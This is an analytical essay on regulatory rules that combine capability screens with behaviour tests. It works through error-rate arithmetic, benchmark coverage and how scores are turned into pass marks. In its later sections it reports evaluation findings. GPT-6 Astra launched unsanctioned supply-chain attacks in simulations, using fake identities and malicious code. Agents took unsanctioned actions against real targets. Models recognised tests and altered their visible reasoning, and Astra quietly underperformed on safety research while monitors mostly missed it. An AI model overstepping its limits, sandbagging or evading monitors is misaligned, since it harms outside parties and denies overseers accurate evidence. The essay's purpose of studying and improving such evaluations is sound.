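Suppose a regulator must classify 200 models, of which 20 are hazardous. A capability screen flags 90% of the hazardous models and 20% of the other 180. A behaviour test flags 60% of the hazardous models and 10% of the others. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so within each group, a model's result on one test does not help predict its result on the other.

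Used alone, the capability screen flags 0.9 × 20 = 18 hazardous models and 0.2 × 180 = 36 harmless ones. The behaviour test flags 0.6 × 20 = 12 hazardous models and 0.1 × 180 = 18 harmless ones.

An AND rule covers a model only if both tests flag it. This has a 54% chance of happening for a hazardous model (0.9 × 0.6) and a 2% chance for a harmless one (0.2 × 0.1), so on average the rule catches 10.8 hazardous models and raises 3.6 false alarms. An OR rule misses a hazardous model only if both tests miss it, which has a 4% chance (0.1 × 0.4), so it catches 19.2 on average. There is a 72% chance that neither test flags a harmless model (0.8 × 0.9), and the other 28% of the 180 harmless models produce an average of 50.4 false alarms.

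For the lowered line, we also assume that a second, lower capability line would flag 95% of the hazardous models and 40% of the harmless ones. One hazardous model and 36 harmless ones then lie between the two lines, and only these 37 need the behaviour test. On average, the test flags 0.6 hazardous models and 3.6 harmless ones.

| Rule | Hazardous models covered | Hazardous models missed | False alarms | Behaviour tests |
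|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-only | 18 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| Behaviour-only | 12 | 8 | 18 | 200 |
| Both required (AND), testing every model | 10.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 200 |
| Screen, then test | 10.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 54 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 19.2 | 0.8 | 50.4 | 146 |
| Lowered line | 18.6 | 1.4 | 39.6 | 37 |

After screening all 200 models for capability, the AND rule requires behaviour tests for only the 54 (18 + 36) above the capability line. The OR rule requires them for only the other 146.

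In this example, three-quarters of the models that the AND rule covers are hazardous, compared with a third under capability-only screening. However, the AND rule misses almost half of the hazardous models. Of its 9.2 misses, 7.2 are capable models that the behaviour test wrongly cleared. The other two are weak models below the capability line, the small specialised kind that critics of AND rules usually mention.

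### When the two tests err on the same models

Assuming that the capability screen and the behaviour test are independent is convenient but probably wrong. If both partly measure the same thing, they will tend to flag the same models, whether or not those models are hazardous. At the extreme, the behaviour test flags only models that the capability screen has flagged.

| Overlap between the tests | AND: hits | AND: false alarms | OR: hits | OR: false alarms |
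|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10.8 | 3.6 | 19.2 | 50.4 |
| Halfway | 11.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 43.2 |
| Complete | 12 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

With complete overlap, the AND rule gives the same results as the behaviour test alone, and the OR rule gives the same results as the capability screen alone, so using both tests has no benefit over using one. The overlap harms the AND rule mainly by increasing its false alarms fivefold, while its hits barely change.

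The two tests can also make their errors on different models. Suppose the behaviour test works best on weak models, so it flags both hazardous models that the screen missed, and all its false alarms are weak models too. The AND rule then catches 10 hazardous models with no false alarms, while the OR rule catches all 20 with 54 false alarms. A regulator therefore needs to know which models each test gets wrong, as well as how many.

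### What the public benchmarks leave out

A test cannot detect a property that none of its questions cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. It used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and whichever of three language models agreed with them best then labelled the whole collection. That model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

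The table shows what they found for loss of control.

| Property relevant to loss of control | Questions |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Pursuing its own goals or seeking power | 15 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |

These 844 questions are 0.4% of the collection, and even that figure overstates the coverage. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories, which a model could have and still behave badly. Without those 813, only 31 questions remain. Slightly more questions cover dangerous skills, with 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 31 on offensive cyber skills.

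Prandi and colleagues report much better coverage of harmful manipulation, at 88.2%, but the figure is misleading. They add up the counts for five properties, so a question that bears on two of them counts twice. Almost all of the total comes from questions about false statements and social bias, and only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gap. Several of the six test general knowledge or reasoning and weren't designed to detect a scheming model. The study also leaves out the specialised tests that developers and government institutes run themselves, so it doesn't show that evading oversight goes untested. The finding does mean that a regulator can't assemble the hazardous-property half of a combined criterion from the benchmark scores that developers routinely publish. For loss of control, the regulator would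 have to commission new tests or rely on the developer's own.

### One set of answers, two sets of scores

Even with suitable questions, someone has to turn thousands of answers into a score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU code requires providers to assess, and ran them on 18 models. They tested each model on the original items, on several altered forms that changed the wording, tone or framing or asked the model to reconsider its answer, and on a longer scenario. The scenario gave the model a job, background documents and a user with a reason for asking. The final score excludes answers to the original items, since those public questions may have been in a model's training data.

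The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The average score combines all the altered forms and the scenario. The worst-case score averages the model's lowest result on each item. Every model's worst-case score is 14 to 37 points lower than its average score.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
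| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Ranking the models by their worst-case score instead of their average changes the order in places. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead of GPT-oss-120b on the average and slightly behind it in the worst case. Three models that are almost level on the average, at about 72, are as much as 14 points apart in the worst case. Most of the changes in rank are swaps between neighbours, so the choice of score matters more for a rule with a fixed pass mark than for a ranking. With a pass mark of 60, 16 of the 18 models would pass on the average and seven in the worst case.

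Part of the drop from average to worst-case scores is arithmetic. If each item has five versions and a model has an independent 10% chance of failing each one, its average score is 90%. Its chance of passing all five versions of an item is 0.9^5, or 59%, so its worst-case score is 59%, even though no version is harder for it than any other. With ten versions, the worst-case score would be 35%. A law that used worst-case scores would have to fix the number of versions, or an evaluator could fail almost any model by adding more.

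Whether worst-case or average behavior is the better measure depends on the harm. The worst case is more informative about misuse, because an attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and needs to succeed only once. The average is a better guide to a tendency that does its damage across ordinary use, such as bias in staff scheduling.

Rewording can also change what an item tests. A person who compared 96 reworded items with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. A model's manipulation score may therefore depend partly on items that test something else.

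### Counting capability twice

A behaviour test adds little to a capability screen if it mostly measures capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues called presenting such results as progress in safety "safetywashing". Prandi and colleagues summarise this work as finding that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks better than any deliberate safety feature.

In their own results, for example, more than 80% of the questions they use to measure the tendency to hallucinate come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A model that learns more facts therefore scores better on this propensity without becoming more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

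The overlap can distort an AND rule in two opposite ways. If the supposed test of tendencies actually measures skill, as the time horizon in the dual-trigger framework does, capable models fail it and the rule in effect screens for capability twice, much as it would if the overlap were complete. If knowledge raises scores on the safety benchmark, the same ability that puts the leading models above the capability line also lets them pass the benchmark, so the rule would miss them. Most of the models that the benchmark flagged would be weak ones, which an AND rule ignores.

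More capable models do not always score higher in the newer pipeline. Claude Sonnet 5 has a lower average than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.5 has a lower average than Grok 4.3, and Llama 4 Maverick does worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Three pairs can't establish a trend, and a small model may look safe partly because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful answer. Still, these pairs suggest that the choice of benchmarks largely determines how much a rule's capability and hazardous-property thresholds overlap.

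Emmerson and colleagues keep the two apart and let the user decide how to mix them. If s is the safety score, c is a capability index from 0 to 100 and w is the weight on capability, the combined score is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

At a capability weight of w = 0 only behaviour counts, and at w = 1 only capability does. For example, a capable, well-behaved model might have a behaviour score of s = 80 and a capability score of c = 50, while a weaker, worse-behaved one has s = 65 and c = 20. The first model rates as safer at w = 0, by 80 to 65, but the second rates as safer at w = 0.5, by 72 to 63. The order flips at a weight of about 0.31.

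The formula works like a gradual OR rule, since the safety score approaches zero if the model behaves very badly or if its capability nears the top of the index. The weight w expresses a judgement about how much danger capability adds, so no experiment can determine its right value. A regulator that adopted the formula would have to defend its choice of w, much as it would a threshold.

### How often Astra attacked targets it was not asked to attack

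Question-and-answer benchmarks provide little evidence of how an agent behaves over many steps. In several recent incidents, AI agents asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation went on to attack outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra for this tendency before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute recreated this kind of situation using language models to simulate the whole environment, so that the agent's actions had no real effect. To see what the model would attempt, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

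The behaviour counted was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), Astra typically chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for review. In some runs it disputed accurate security reviews.

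| Model and conditions | Runs with a complete attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the same ten with clearer limits | 4 of 49 (8%) |

For the last row, AISI told the model plainly that anything not on a list was out of scope. This one change cut the rate by more than four-fifths. A propensity measured this way is a rate for a particular set of situations and instructions, and it can vary several-fold for the same model.

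This makes it hard to turn the result into a yes or no. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, offers a method for skills. An evaluator runs tests of increasing difficulty several times each and sets the model's level at the difficulty where its success rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. Tendencies have no such agreed scale of difficulty. If a regulator applied the 10% figure anyway, Astra would have the hazardous property in the main test and Sol would not, but Astra would not have it under the clearer instructions. Even that result is uncertain, because 4 attacks in 49 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%.

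According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, most of OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round, although Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. These results may be consistent with AISI's, because OpenAI may have trained Astra successfully against the lapses it tested for, while AISI looked at a different one. If a rule asked whether a model "has" a harmful propensity, the developer and the government institute would give different answers.

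AISI's rates may also partly reflect what each model could do, because completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination. Astra has far more of that skill than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. If the rates do partly reflect skill, the tests of skill and tendency overlap.

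If a model misbehaves in none of n independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such runs, for example, the rate could still be 1%. To show that a model exceeds its authority in fewer than 0.01% of tasks, a company would need around 30,000 runs in which it never does so, and those runs would have to resemble the tasks the model will really face.

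### Models that notice the test or hold back

AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limit on its result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It is unclear whether this makes the 29.2% figure too high or too low. A model that recognises a simulation might attack because nobody can get hurt, or it might behave better because it expects someone to be watching.

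The behaviour also occurs outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven leading models that had live internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent used fake identities to try to slip malicious code into a real software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. We can't infer from these results how often Astra would do the same, since the reported actions came from other models.

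Models seem to be growing more aware of when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He infers that future versions will always be aware unless developers change their approach. That goes beyond the evidence, but counting visible signs would miss a model that noticed the test without showing it.

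Evaluators often look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but this method is also becoming less reliable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of whether models can alter that reasoning when told to. For reasoning of medium length, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI is studying other signals, including activity inside the model.

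Sandbagging also makes hazardous properties harder to measure. OpenAI's tests before Astra's release showed only that the model could sandbag when asked to. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This sounds more like a tendency, although the report's summary doesn't give a rate of underperformance.

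The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use test methods that minimize underestimation of the model and deception by it. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reporting on such methods for models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described any.

These failures weaken the AND rule much more than the OR rule. Suppose that, in the 200-model example, the 18 hazardous models above the capability line recognise tests well enough to cut the behaviour test's detection rate for them from 60% to 30%. The AND rule then catches 5.4 hazardous models instead of 10.8. The OR rule still catches 19.2, because the capability screen catches all 18 regardless of their behaviour test results.

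That protection depends on how the regulator measures capability. A model that underperforms on purpose can lower its benchmark scores as well, and then even an OR rule may miss it. Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but it is the only measure in these rules that a model's own behaviour can't affect.

### Choosing a rule by the cost of its mistakes

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of M units, the AND rule's total loss in the original example, with independent errors, is 9.2 × M + 3.6. This leaves aside the cost of the tests. The table gives the totals for several values of M.

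| Rule | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-only | 40 | 46 | 56 | 96 |
| Behaviour-only | 34 | 58 | 98 | 258 |
| Both required (AND) | 22 | 49.6 | 95.6 | 279.6 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 52 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 74.4 |
| Lowered line | 42.4 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 81.6 |

The AND rule's errors do the least total harm when a miss is less than about 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Capability-only screening is narrowly best from there up to a ratio of 6, the lowered line is best from 6 to 18, and the OR rule is best from 18 to 162. Above 162, it is better to cover all 200 models and skip the tests. Behaviour-only screening is never best with these error rates, though it would be if the behaviour test were much more accurate.

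So the choice of rule should depend partly on how heavy the duties are for covered models. If coverage means only registering a model or reporting on it, a false alarm does little harm and M is large, which favours an OR rule or a lower threshold. If coverage means a ban, a false alarm could deprive people of a useful model. An AND rule then becomes more attractive, unless a miss would do far more harm than even a mistaken ban, as with pandemic pathogens.

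The AND rule looks better, however, when hazardous models are rare. If only two of the 200 models were hazardous, almost every alarm would be false under most rules, and the AND rule would do better than capability-only screening until a miss was about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks dangerous tendencies are rare can therefore reasonably prefer an AND rule even for quite serious harms. That argument fails if the few hazardous models are also the best at passing tests.

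A regulator can also keep the AND structure but make the behaviour test harder to pass, exempting a capable model only if its developer produces strong evidence of safety. Suppose this stricter test catches 90% of hazardous models but also flags 40% of harmless ones. The rule then has 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2 hits and 0.2 × 0.4 × 180 = 14.4 false alarms. Its total loss is lower than that of the original AND rule when M is above 2, and lower than that of capability-only screening when M is below 12. This result supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the drafts of SB 1047 did. However, it depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, which is doubtful for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

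Nobody knows the error rates of real tests, which these comparisons need. A false alarm may be discovered when a restricted model turns out to be harmless, but a hazardous model that passed its test looks the same as a safe one until it does harm. Evaluators can learn something about these rates by planting the hazard themselves, as OpenAI did when it told Astra to underperform and counted how often the monitor noticed. A regulator could require this kind of check for any behaviour test before letting a pass exempt a model. The developer would train some models to have the hazardous property, mix them with ordinary ones, and let outside evaluators try to tell them apart.
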